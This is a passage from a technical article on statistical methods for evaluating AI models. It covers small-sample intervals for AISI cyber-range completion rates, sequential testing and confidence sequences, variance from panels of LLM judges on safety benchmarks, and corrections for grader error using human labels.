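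### Why the usual formula fails with ten runs

The usual 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve, which the central limit theorem (CLT) guarantees only for large samples. With ten runs, the estimate can take only eleven values, and its distribution is lopsided unless the true rate is near 50%. The formula also estimates the standard error from the observed rate p and the number of runs n, as √(p(1 − p)/n). This estimate is poor when n is small, and it is zero when all the runs succeed or all fail.

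*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this interval on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. The simulations drew each model's true success rate uniformly from 0 to 1. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The same calculation for ten runs gives about 77%.

They recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval still uses the bell curve, but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one, so it never has zero width. The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the true rate before any data is collected. With a uniform prior, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the distribution becomes Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), and the interval covers its middle 95%.

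The table compares the intervals for four results. The 1 out of 10 is a later result on "The Last Ones" for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Mathur reports the 12 out of 12, for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Completed runs | Usual formula | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
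| 1 of 10 | −9% to 29% | 0.3% to 45% | 2% to 40% | 2% to 41% |
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 7% to 65% | 11% to 60% | 11% to 61% |
| 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% | 31% to 83% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% to 100% | 74% to 100% | 76% to 100% | 75% to 100% |

The usual formula gives an impossible negative lower limit in the first row and an interval of zero width in the last. It is also unreliable in the middle rows, where its intervals look reasonable. If the true completion rate is 30%, the usual interval from ten runs contains it 84% of the time, compared with 92% for the Wilson and Bayesian intervals and 99% for the exact interval. If the true rate is 10%, the usual interval contains it only 65% of the time, mainly because ten failures in a row give an interval from 0% to 0%.

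Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson and Bayesian intervals because the exact one is wider than necessary. Their simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian interval because it draws the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the prior assumes, which guarantees the right coverage on average. They also tried other distributions and found that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual formula. For ten runs, avoiding the usual formula matters much more than which of the three alternatives is chosen. The exact interval guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate, which may justify some extra width in a safety evaluation.

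The Bayesian method also gives the probability that one model is better than another. With uniform priors, the probability that the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint has the higher completion rate is 90%. Part of the apparent conflict with the p-value of 0.37 comes from the priors. Bowyer and colleagues explain that Fisher's test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with very pessimistic priors, which assume perfect performance from one model and the worst possible from the other. With such priors favoring the older checkpoint, the probability that the newer one is better falls to 82%, which is exactly one minus the one-sided p-value of 0.185.

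Neither figure measures how much better it is. With uniform priors, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 12 points worse to about 60 points better. A reader who sees only "90% probability of improvement" could easily miss this uncertainty.

In every run, a network misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The interval of 74% to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore applies to the misconfigured network, and more runs would not correct the problem.

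GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 of its uninterrupted runs, while an infrastructure failure cut a twelfth short. The exact interval for its success rate is 72% to 100% without that run, and 62% to 99.8% if the run counts as a failure. Excluding it is fair if the fault was unrelated to the model's progress, as AISI says. In general, though, slow runs are exposed to such faults for longer, so excluding interrupted runs can make a model look better than it is.

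A few runs are enough to detect a very large difference. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes AISI's finding that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve Zero Energy in any attempt. Compared with 12 successes in 12 runs, three failures in three runs would give a p-value of 0.002.

### Counting steps instead of completions

A run that fails at step 31 and one that fails at step 2 both count as failures, so AISI also reports the average number of steps completed. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps in April, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. No model before Mythos Preview had completed the attack, so completions alone could not have ranked the earlier models.

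To judge whether 22 is significantly more than 16, we need the standard deviation between runs. The published averages give a lower limit for Mythos Preview's. Its three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18. Even if all seven stopped at the same point, the standard deviation would be 6.9 steps. Even then, the lead over Opus 4.6 is significant only if Opus 4.6's standard deviation is below about 6 steps. The averages therefore don't establish that Mythos Preview gets further, although it may well.

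Steps within a run depend on one another, because a model that gets stuck early also misses every later step. If each step succeeded independently 69% of the time, the number completed per run would have a standard deviation of only 2.6. The true variance is at least seven times the variance under independence. This ratio is the design effect, so the 320 steps in the ten runs provide no more information than 46 independent steps.

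AISI's charts show the range from the worst run to the best as a shaded band around each average. Such a band tends to widen with more runs, as does the gap between the best and worst full runs on SWE-bench Verified. Several older models had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 beyond that. If the spread between runs stayed constant, losing ten runs would narrow these models' bands by about a third at 10 million tokens. Standard errors of the averages would not shrink just because there were fewer runs.

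Step counts can also help compare models that sometimes complete the attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, and that the strongest models completed the attack six or seven times out of ten. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes Kimi K3's performance as "significantly below" that of the most recent frontier models.

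A single run can determine whether the difference in completions is statistically significant. One completion against six gives a p-value of 0.057, and one against seven gives 0.020. The gap of 11.5 steps is at least 4.7 standard errors if the standard deviations are as small as the published figures allow. If the standard deviations are twice as large, the gap is still about 2.4 standard errors. The step counts therefore support the institutes' conclusion, and a change in one run would be less likely to overturn it.

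The extra information comes at the cost of measuring something different. A model that always stops after step 22 has the same average as Mythos Preview in April, but it never takes over the network. The average also depends on how the designers divided the attack into steps, since splitting an early stage into five steps instead of two rewards every model that passes it. And it stops separating the best models once most of their runs reach all 32 steps. (Testing each step separately is another option, but it is a different design.)

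The number of completed attacks is the better main result for judging how dangerous a model is, because the harm comes mostly from finished attacks. The number of steps completed is more useful for tracking progress among models that rarely finish. An evaluator who reports both should decide in advance which one to base a comparison on, because testing both for significance raises the false-positive rate.

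### What happens when the evaluator keeps checking

When each run costs hundreds of dollars, evaluators may want to save money by stopping as soon as the difference is significant. Checking repeatedly with an ordinary test produces too many false positives. Suppose two models are equally good and an evaluator tests the difference after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 runs each, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05. The probability of a false positive is then about 14% instead of the intended 5%.

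Each look is another opportunity for the difference to exceed 1.96 standard errors by chance. Five independent tests would give a false-positive rate of 23%. The rate here is lower because the later looks include the earlier data. With two looks it is about 8%, and with ten about 19%. An evaluator who never stopped collecting data and looked after every run would be certain to find a significant difference eventually.

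Stopping early adds false positives only when the evaluator stops because the result is significant. Stopping because the difference seems unlikely to become significant lowers power instead.

If the evaluator knows the number of looks in advance, the simplest correction is a stricter threshold. For five equally spaced looks, requiring 2.41 standard errors at each look instead of 1.96 keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The evaluation needs about 23% more runs if it goes to the end, but it often stops earlier.

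### Wald's test, run by run

Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, allows a decision after every run. The evaluator picks two possible completion rates, here 30% and 60%, and tracks the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far at the 60% rate divided by their probability at the 30% rate. The ratio starts at 1. A completed run is twice as likely at the 60% rate, so it multiplies the ratio by 2. A failed run has a probability of 40% at the 60% rate and 70% at the 30% rate, so it multiplies the ratio by 4/7.

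For a false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 80%, the evaluator decides for a completion rate of 60% when the ratio reaches 0.80/0.05 = 16, and for 30% when it falls to 0.20/0.95 = 0.21. Four completions in a row at the start give a ratio of 16, and three failures in a row at the start give 0.19, so either streak ends the test.

Wald also found a simple approximation for the average number of runs, using the logarithm of the ratio. If the true rate is 30%, one run changes the logarithm on average by

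0.3 × ln 2 + 0.7 × ln(4/7) = −0.184

The test ends at the lower limit 95% of the time and at the upper limit 5% of the time, so the average final value is 0.95 × ln 0.21 + 0.05 × ln 16, or about −1.34. The value falls by an average of 0.184 per run, so the test takes 1.34/0.184 = 7.3 runs on average. The same calculation for a true rate of 60% gives 9.9 runs.

These figures are slightly optimistic because they assume that the ratio stops exactly at a limit, when it usually overshoots. Adding up the probabilities of all possible sequences of runs gives the exact values. The table compares them with those of a fixed one-sided test of 15 runs, which decides for 60% if at least eight succeed.

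| | Fixed test | Wald's test |
|---|---|---|
| Decides for 60% when the true rate is 30% | 5% | 4% |
| Decides for 60% when the true rate is 60% | 79% | 84% |
| Average runs at a true rate of 30% | 15 | 8.8 |
| Average runs at a true rate of 60% | 15 | 11.8 |
| Chance of needing more than 15 runs, at 30% and 60% | 0 | 13% and 22% |

Wald's test makes fewer errors than the fixed test and uses fewer runs on average. A fixed test with equally low error rates would need about 18 or 19 runs. However, the evaluator cannot know in advance how many runs Wald's test will take, and it tends to take the most when the true rate lies between the two rates it compares.

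The savings from Wald's test vary across AISI's published results. With 3 completions and 7 failures, the test would have accepted a 30% completion rate by the tenth run, whatever the order. With 6 completions and 4 failures, it could still have been inconclusive, because the likelihood ratio after ten runs is 6.8. For GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 completions on Zero Energy, it would have stopped after four runs and saved about $1,300.

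But Wald's test, though efficient for choosing between two named rates, is a poor way to estimate a rate. AISI would have learned much less about the rate from four completions out of four. Even if an evaluator had planned exactly four runs, the exact interval would be 40% to 100%, against 74% to 100% for twelve.

The test above also compares one model with a fixed standard. To compare two models whose rates are both uncertain, the evaluator can run them in pairs and count only the pairs in which exactly one succeeds, as in McNemar's test. If the true rates are 30% and 60%, the better model wins 78% of those pairs. By Wald's approximation, a sequential test then needs an average of about 22 runs per model, compared with about 31 for a one-sided test with a fixed number of runs.

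### Intervals that stay valid whenever one stops

An ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the number of runs does not depend on the results. A confidence sequence removes this condition. It gives an interval after every run, and the probability that any of these intervals misses the true rate is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore stop for any reason, including that the interval looks good, or continue past the planned stopping point.

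Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, explain the construction of a confidence sequence as a series of bets. For every candidate rate, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets against that rate, at odds that would be fair if the rate were correct. If it is correct, the gambler cannot expect to profit, and by Ville's inequality the probability that their money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The confidence sequence keeps every rate for which the gambler has less than $20.

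One simple version spreads the gambler's money evenly over all alternative rates from 0 to 1. After s completions and f failures, the money held against a candidate rate m is

1 / [(s + f + 1) × C(s + f, s) × m^s × (1 − m)^f]

where C(s + f, s) is the number of possible orders. For 3 completions out of 10, this stays below $20 for rates between 4% and 73%, whereas the exact interval for a planned ten runs was 7% to 65%. For 6 out of 10, the range is 19% to 92% instead of 26% to 88%. Four completions out of four give 32% to 100%, and this range remains valid if the evaluator stopped because of those four completions.

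This sequence is wider because it lets the evaluator stop at any time. At ten runs it is about 19% wider than the exact interval. The difference grows with the sample, because the evaluator has had more chances to stop. After 100 runs of a model that completes half of them, the sequence extends about 3.1 standard errors on either side, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. It needs about 290 runs to be as narrow as an ordinary interval from 100.

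Hsu and Shekhar recently applied these methods to benchmarks with many questions. They use earlier models' results to predict which questions a new model will answer correctly, then choose the most informative questions to ask next. Their confidence sequence stays valid even if the predictions are wrong, but it shrinks more slowly when they are poor. Choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than the more elaborate rules, partly because the gambler must place smaller bets when a rule almost never picks certain questions, so evidence accumulates more slowly.

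*CELEUS* (2026) uses the same kind of betting process with selected questions and surrogate scores calculated in advance. It rejects a hypothesis when the process reaches 1/α, which keeps the false-positive rate at or below α no matter when the evaluator stops. In Kotawala's leaderboard analysis, a test of this type roughly doubled the threshold and left one more pair of MMLU-Pro models unresolved.

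For a test like "The Last Ones", a confidence sequence is useful if AISI wants to publish results during testing or add runs when a model's result is surprising. If AISI always stops at ten runs, the exact interval is valid and narrower than the confidence sequence.

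## Safety answers scored by several model judges

A program can check whether an agent has taken over a simulated network, but not whether a chatbot's answer about self-harm is safe. Evaluators often leave that decision to another language model, called a judge. Some judges are stricter than others, and they disagree about particular answers, so the score depends partly on which judges the evaluator used. Adding questions or sampling more answers doesn't remove this dependence.

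### 50,760 verdicts on 141 answers

Solomon Messing measured the effect in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. He used AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that covers 12 hazard categories, such as hate speech and violent crime. He took three prompts from each category and had four models answer each prompt once: GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. He dropped three refusals, which left 141 items, each a prompt with one model's answer.

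Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) labelled every item safe or unsafe. Each judge labelled each item eight times under every combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. Of the 50,760 verdicts, about 94% were "safe", and the judges were unanimous on most items.

The paper's current revision breaks down the variance of the average score. The choice of the three-judge panel accounts for 43.8% of it, disagreement between judges about particular items for 16.7%, and the wording of the instructions for under 0.5%. A version dated May 2026 instead breaks down the variance of a single verdict, where disagreement about particular items is the largest part, at 43.9%. The choice of panel matters more for the average because a judge's general strictness hardly affects any one verdict but shifts all 141 in the same direction, so averaging over items does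 not remove this effect.

The figure for wording is probably lower than it would be in practice, because a language model wrote the alternative instructions as paraphrases of a single original. Instructions written by different researchers would vary more.

### Separating the judges from the items

Messing gets these shares from a mixed model, a regression that treats some influences as random draws and estimates how much each varies. The model represents a verdict (1 for safe, 0 for unsafe) as the sum of the overall average, an effect of the item, an effect of the judge, an effect specific to that pairing of judge and item, and a random remainder. It also has similar terms for wording and temperature.

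Because every judge scored every item, comparing averages separates the effects of the item, the judge, and their pairing. Suppose that 94% of all verdicts are "safe", one item averages 80% across judges, and one judge averages 91% across items. If the item and judge effects simply added, this judge would call this item safe 77% of the time (80 + 91 − 94). If it does so in only 10% of its repeated verdicts, the 67-point difference is attributed to the pairing. The item-by-judge variance is the variance of these differences across all pairings, after correcting for random variation between repeats.

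With only one verdict per judge and item, a lasting disagreement can't be distinguished from random variation. Each repeat also has to be a new judgment. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) describes a study in which 99.8% of repeated judgments were initially exact copies because the service relaying the requests had stored the earlier replies, which would have made the judges appear almost perfectly consistent.

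The safety analysis has too few judges to estimate the variance in strictness precisely. However many verdicts there are, that estimate is based on only three judge averages. For three draws from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the variance runs from about 0.27 to 40 times the estimate, so the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half to six times the estimated one. The 43.8% figure is therefore very rough.

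The usual interval of ±1.96 standard errors is also too narrow here. With three judges, if differences in strictness were the only source of error, this interval would contain the average over all possible judges only 81% of the time, and 95% coverage would require ±4.30 standard errors. Messing warns of coverage between 80% and 90% when a source of variation has only about three levels, such as three judges, and recommends a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from the fitted model to find a wider interval.

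### Each component has its own divisor

Suppose a model answers each of n questions K times, and each of J judges scores every answer once. The two-part formula for the variance of a mean score then grows to five terms:

variance of the mean score = items/n + judges/J + item-by-judge/(nJ) + repeated answers/(nK) + remainder/(nJK)

Each divisor is the number of independent draws of that component. There are only J judges, so adding questions does not reduce the second term. There are nJ question-judge pairs and nK answers. If the evaluator also varies the wording of the judge's instructions, the formula gains a term for wording, divided by the number of wordings, and the corresponding interaction terms.

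The next table uses round numbers that roughly match the AILuminate results, with n = 141, J = 3 and K = 1. The variance for repeated answers is an assumption, because Messing collected only one answer per prompt from each model.

| Component | Variance in one verdict | Share of one verdict | Divisor | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.0120 | 21% | 141 | 23% |
| Judges | 0.0005 | 1% | 3 | 44% |
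| Item-by-judge | 0.0250 | 44% | 423 | 16% |
| Repeated answers | 0.0040 | 7% | 141 | 8% |
| Remainder | 0.0150 | 27% | 423 | 9% |

A judge variance of 0.0005 means that judges' overall rates of "safe" verdicts have a standard deviation of only 2.2 percentage points. This variance is one-fiftieth of the item-by-judge variance but contributes almost three times as much to the error of the average.

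| Questions | Judges | Answers per question | Verdicts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 141 | 1 | 1 | 141 | 3.0 points |
| 1,410 | 1 | 1 | 1,410 | 2.3 points |
| 141 | 3 | 1 | 423 | 1.9 points |
| 141 | 3 | 10 | 4,230 | 1.8 points |
| 1,410 | 3 | 1 | 4,230 | 1.4 points |
| 141 | 10 | 1 | 1,410 | 1.4 points |
| Unlimited | 3 | Any number | Unlimited | 1.3 points |

With three judges, the standard error cannot fall below √(0.0005/3), or 1.3 points. Using ten times as many questions brings it close to that limit. Adding seven judges instead gives about the same precision with a third as many verdicts and no new questions. Sampling ten answers per question barely reduces the error.

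An evaluator who needs a standard error of 1 point therefore has to decide the number of judges first. With five judges, differences among the judges alone produce a standard error of 1 point, even with unlimited questions. Six judges would need about 1,360 questions to reach the target, ten would need 400, and twenty would need 240. Of these three plans, the one with ten judges needs the fewest verdicts, 4,000.

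### Does the planning exercise predict the error?

The evaluator plans with the D-study introduced earlier, putting new values of n, J and K into the formula. This requires every judge to score every pilot item several times.

Messing projected the standard error of 360 designs for the safety benchmark. Compared with one judge and one wording, using three judges with three wordings each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Going to five wordings and eight repeats would raise the cost to 120 times the original and reduce the standard error by only another 3%.

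The diminishing returns are believable, but the exact percentages are inconsistent. By the May version's own variance shares, the change to three judges and three wordings should cut the standard error by about 35%. Doubling the number of items lowers the variance by 38.7% in that version's main text but by 17.8% in its supporting information. Both parts rank the options in the same order, and in both, adding items helps most and cutting to one judge does the most harm.

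He tested the method on another dataset, in which judges assessed 150 items for ideology. A pilot of 30 items predicted the variance of the full design to within 5.8% when judges chose between two answers. When they rated answers from 1 to 5, the prediction was 25.5% too low. An evaluation sized on such an underestimate would have about 68% power instead of 80%. The pilot was a subset of the full data and used the same judges, so the test doesn't show how well three judges represent other judges.

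A test on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, has a similar limit. It used 4,676 matches and treated the average over three judges and five wordings as the true value. Ordinary 95% intervals from a single judge and wording contained this value about 95% of the time with 100 matches, but only 79% of the time with 2,000, because more data narrowed the intervals without moving them closer to the true value. Intervals that included terms for judge and wording contained it at least 95% of the time. This was almost guaranteed, because they were centred on results from the same judges and wordings used to define the true value.

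Anand tested the divisor J more directly. He split nine judges into random groups of two or three, averaged the scores within each group, and measured how much the group averages still disagreed about which systems were better. The remaining variance was 0.93 to 1.11 times what dividing by the group size predicts.

### What cancels when the same judges score two systems

Using the same judges to compare two systems removes much of this error. A judge that passes 3% fewer answers from every system lowers both scores equally. A judge that is unusually strict on one question, whichever system answers it, also leaves the difference between the scores unchanged. The judge and item-by-judge terms cancel, as shared difficulty does in any paired comparison.

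Reactions to a particular system remain. One judge may favour long answers, or the style of its own model family, and a system with that style gains an advantage that another judge would not give it. With one answer per system and question, scored R times by each judge, the variance is

variance of the difference = 2 × [system-by-item/n + system-by-judge/J + system-by-item-by-judge/(nJ) + remainder/(nJR)]

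The second term contains no n, so judges set a floor for comparisons too, at √(2 × system-by-judge/J).

The AILuminate analysis can't show how high that floor is. Each of its items is a prompt paired with an answer, so its item-by-judge variance combines judge-specific effects of the prompt and the answer on the score, and only the prompt effects cancel.

### The floor in chatbot benchmarks

Anand measured the system-by-judge variance directly, using about 350,000 judgments. The systems were 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Nine judges rated every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The questions came from the chatbot benchmarks MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, and from a fourth set of questions that he selected because systems scored very differently on them.

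He expresses the floor mainly through a reliability coefficient, the share of the variance in average scores that reflects real differences between systems. With one judge and unlimited items, it rises no higher than

system variance / (system variance + system-by-judge variance)

The table gives this ceiling and the number of judges needed to reach a coefficient of 0.8, a conventional standard, with 30 items and three repeats. The smaller panel leaves out three judges that nobody would choose today: a deliberately weak one, an outdated one, and a duplicate accessed through another provider.

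| Items | Ceiling, all nine judges | Judges needed | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Selected items | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |

The smallest detectable difference is more useful for planning. On MT-Bench, using data from all nine judges, it is 0.63 points on the 0–5 scale when one judge scores 30 items, and 0.54 when one judge scores the full 80. Anand's variances imply 0.47 for one judge with unlimited items. With 30 items, two judges would lower the difference to about 0.48, and five to about 0.37. Anand uses a threshold of 1.96 standard errors, so the values must be about 43% larger for 80% power, which raises the 0.54 to 0.77.

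His advice is to spend on judges before items once there is a modest number of items. The formula explains how the split should change with the budget. If B = nJ is the number of judgments per system, one run each, only the first two terms depend on how the evaluator divides B. They are equal, and their sum is smallest, at

J = √(B × system-by-judge / system-by-item)

On MT-Bench the ratio of the two variances is about 0.1. This gives 3.5 judges for 120 judgments, 6 for 360 and 10.5 for 1,080, and his own search over designs found 4, 6 and 10. The best number of judges keeps growing with the budget. Repeating a judgment with the same judge was never worthwhile. (This counts only the cost of judging. When questions or answers are expensive, more judges per answer pay off.)

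Better instructions can substitute for a larger panel. On matched data, the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3 with MT-Bench's own template, which uses a 1-to-10 scale and gives the judge reference answers for some questions.

In a small test, judges chose the better of two answers, comparing 11 systems with a fixed opponent in both orders of presentation. The coefficient's ceiling rose to 0.986, and Anand concludes that one judge is enough. However, the coefficient is high partly because the systems were so unequal, with win rates between 10% and 87%. His estimate of the system-by-judge variance, 0.0011, implies that with one judge the smallest detectable difference cannot fall below 9.2 percentage points, however many items are used. With 500 items it is 10.1 points, so almost all of it comes from the judge. Anand attributes it to the limited number of items, but by his own figures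 more items would hardly help, while a second judge would lower it to 7.5 points. The variance estimate is rough, since it rests on four judges and came out at 0.0003 and 0.0008 when he analysed each order separately.

A system's win rate was 8.6 points higher when its answer came first, so an evaluator has to run both orders, however many judges there are.

Anand also collected 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points on the 0–5 scale. All were below the detectable difference for one judge, but they were not necessarily due to chance. His system-by-judge variance comes from systems of very different ages and abilities, whereas a paper often compares a model with a modified version of itself. Judges probably score two such similar systems in similar ways, which would make smaller differences detectable. The improvements may also be real as measured by the one judge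 that each paper used.

### A sample of judges, or one judge by definition

Dividing by J assumes that the judges were drawn at random from all the judges to which the result should apply. Available judges are not a random sample, because a handful of companies make them, often from similar data, and evaluators pick the ones that are cheap and familiar. Among five open-weight judges, Anand found that disagreement was 2.17 times as large between model families as within them, after adjusting for how each judge used the scale. Six judges from one company therefore provide less information than six independent ones, and adding a second route to the same model provides almost no further information.

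The number of judges needed also depends on which models are eligible. MT-Bench needs 25 judges if weak and outdated models are included and 5 if they are not. On 24 of the AILuminate prompts and answers, Messing found that disagreement about particular items made up 60.6% of the variance for three leading closed models, compared with 23.8% for his original panel. The original panel's share was 43.9% on the full set of items, so these percentages also depend on the items used. The results do not suggest that stronger judges will agree.

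Whether to treat judges as fixed depends on whether the claim is meant to hold for other judges, not on whether their habits are stable. A question's difficulty is also stable, but evaluators still count it as sampling noise when they generalise to other questions.

AILuminate defines a grade as one given by its official grader, a fixed ensemble of models. When the judges are fixed in this way, the judges/J term drops out, and the item-by-judge variance becomes part of the ordinary variation between questions. In the worked example, a score from one fixed judge has a standard error of 2.0 points with 141 questions and 0.6 with 1,410. If the judge is instead treated as a sample from judges in general, the standard errors are 3.0 and 2.3. When two systems are compared, a fixed judge's preference for one of them becomes part of the measured difference.

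In an intermediate case, the claim covers a short list of M acceptable judges and the evaluator uses J of them. This multiplies the judge term by about 1 − J/M, and the term disappears when all M judges score the answers.

Fixing the judge is reasonable for tracking one benchmark over time, provided that the exact model version stays available. It is too narrow for a claim that one chatbot is safer than another, because such a claim is not meant to apply only to the scores of one judge, such as GPT-4o. For these claims, treating the judges as a sample is a better approximation, even though they are a poor sample. This approach still misses errors that all the judges share, which only a comparison with human labels can reveal. With just three judges, the evaluator should also publish each judge's score separately, because if all three favour the same system, that agreement is more informative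 than a judge variance estimated from three numbers.

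## Checking an automatic grader against human labels

Human labels on some of the answers show how often an automatic grader errs and how many extra answers the evaluation needs because of those errors. The labels can also be used to correct the score.

### How grading errors shrink a difference

Suppose a grader passes a share Se of the truly correct answers (its sensitivity) and fails a share Sp of the truly wrong ones (its specificity). If a model's true success rate is p, the share of answers that the grader passes is

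q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p) = (Se + Sp − 1) × p + (1 − Sp)

The final term, 1 − Sp, is the same for both models, so it cancels when one model's measured pass rate is subtracted from the other's. The measured difference is therefore the true difference multiplied by Se + Sp − 1. This factor, written g here and usually called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers at the same rate.

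The sample-size formula divides by the squared difference, so the required sample grows by roughly 1/g². The main example in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a judge with Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.7. Its g is 0.6, so a true 7-point difference, between 50% and 57%, shrinks to 4.2 points. Detecting it takes about 2,090 answers per condition instead of 793. That is 2.6 times as many, close to the 1/g² estimate of 2.8.

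The rule underestimates the sample needed when nearly all answers are correct, because grading errors then also add variance. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.9, the rule gives a sample 1.6 times as large as a perfect grader would need. But distinguishing 90% from 95% accuracy takes about 1,310 answers per model, three times the 430 needed with a perfect grader.

A grader can have high accuracy and a low g. If 94% of answers are correct, a grader that passes everything is 94% accurate and has a g of 0. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns about graders that look accurate only because the model they grade is usually right.

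Grading errors require fewer extra questions when each question is sampled several times. In the earlier example with evenly spread success rates, separate questions for each model and a 7-point difference, lowering Se and Sp from 1 to 0.9 raises the number of questions per model from 801 to 1,252 at one answer per question, but only from 321 to 366 at ten. Random grading errors behave like within-question variance, which averaging reduces. This works only if the grader's errors are independent across answers. If its reference answer to a question is wrong, all ten answers to that question get the wrong grade.

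### When the label passes through several stages

Many scores pass through more than one stage. An extractor finds the final answer in the model's text, a filter decides whether it counts as an attempt, and a judge compares it with a reference. Suppose that each stage reads the label from the stage before and sometimes flips it, independently of the other stages. The first stage leaves a gap of g_1 between the pass rates of truly correct and truly wrong answers. The second stage shrinks that gap by its own factor, and so on, so the factors multiply:

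g = g_1 × g_2 × g_3 × …

A stage that reads 90% of correct answers and 90% of wrong answers properly has a factor of 0.8. The table shows how several such stages change the 7-point difference.

| Stages | Combined factor | Observed difference | Sample multiplied by | Answers per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 7.0 points | 1 | 793 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 5.6 points | 1.6 | about 1,200 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 3.6 points | 3.8 | about 3,000 |
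| 5 | 0.33 | 2.3 points | 9.3 | about 7,400 |

(A task whose steps the model itself has to pass is a different kind of chain.)

The product is reliable only if the stages make errors independently. If all five stages get the same tenth of the answers wrong, the final label is wrong only for that tenth, and the factor stays at 0.8. If each stage gets a different tenth wrong, half of all final labels are wrong and the factor is 0. Comparing the final labels with human labels is safer because it measures Se and Sp for the whole chain without any assumption about its parts.

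### When the grader treats two models differently

So far, the grader has made the same mistakes on both models' answers. If it doesn't, two equally good models with true rate p get different scores:

q_A − q_B = p × (Se_A − Se_B) + (1 − p) × (Sp_B − Sp_A)

Suppose models A and B both answer 60% of questions correctly, but the grader passes 95% of A's correct answers and only 90% of B's, perhaps because B formats them unusually. A then appears 3 points better. If the grader also passes 10% of each model's wrong answers, the difference will be statistically significant 28% of the time with 1,000 answers per model and 99% of the time with 10,000. This kind of error is the source of Anand's system-by-judge variance. A larger sample shrinks the standard error but leaves the estimate centered on the wrong value.

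The effect can reverse a result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points better, but with Mistral Large as the judge, it scored 12.7 points worse (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3). The judge's g was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, so its grades barely separated Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, Gemma 3 scored 11.5 points worse, so agreement between the two judges would have falsely suggested that the result was reliable.

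### Correcting the rate

Solving the equation for p gives the corrected rate, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

If the judge from Lee and colleagues passes 60% of answers, the corrected rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 50%. The uncorrected rate is right only when the true rate is 75%, because false passes and false failures then cancel. It is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when the true rate is above 75%.

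The correction removes the bias but does not restore the lost power. Dividing by g restores the size of a difference and magnifies the noise equally. The evaluator also has to estimate Se and Sp, from H_1 answers that people labelled correct and H_0 that they labelled wrong. A small error in Se changes the corrected rate by p/g times as much, and one in Sp by (1 − p)/g times as much. With N judged answers, the squared standard error is therefore

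[q(1 − q)/N + p² × Se(1 − Se)/H_1 + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/H_0] / g²

Only the first term shrinks as the judge grades more answers. In the example, 1,000 judged answers and 100 human labels of each kind give a standard error of 5.2 points, and unlimited judged answers would reduce it only to 4.6. Labelling 200 random answers by hand and ignoring the judge gives a standard error of 3.5 points, so the corrected estimate in this example is less precise than one based on human labels alone.

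Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected rate beats human labels alone. Even in the best case, with a true rate of 50% and unlimited judged answers, a judge with equal Se and Sp needs both to be at least 0.85. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough. Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer, so newer models may do better. On the easier AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini met the condition.

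The formula also fails badly when one kind of label is scarce. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For the MovieLens film catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

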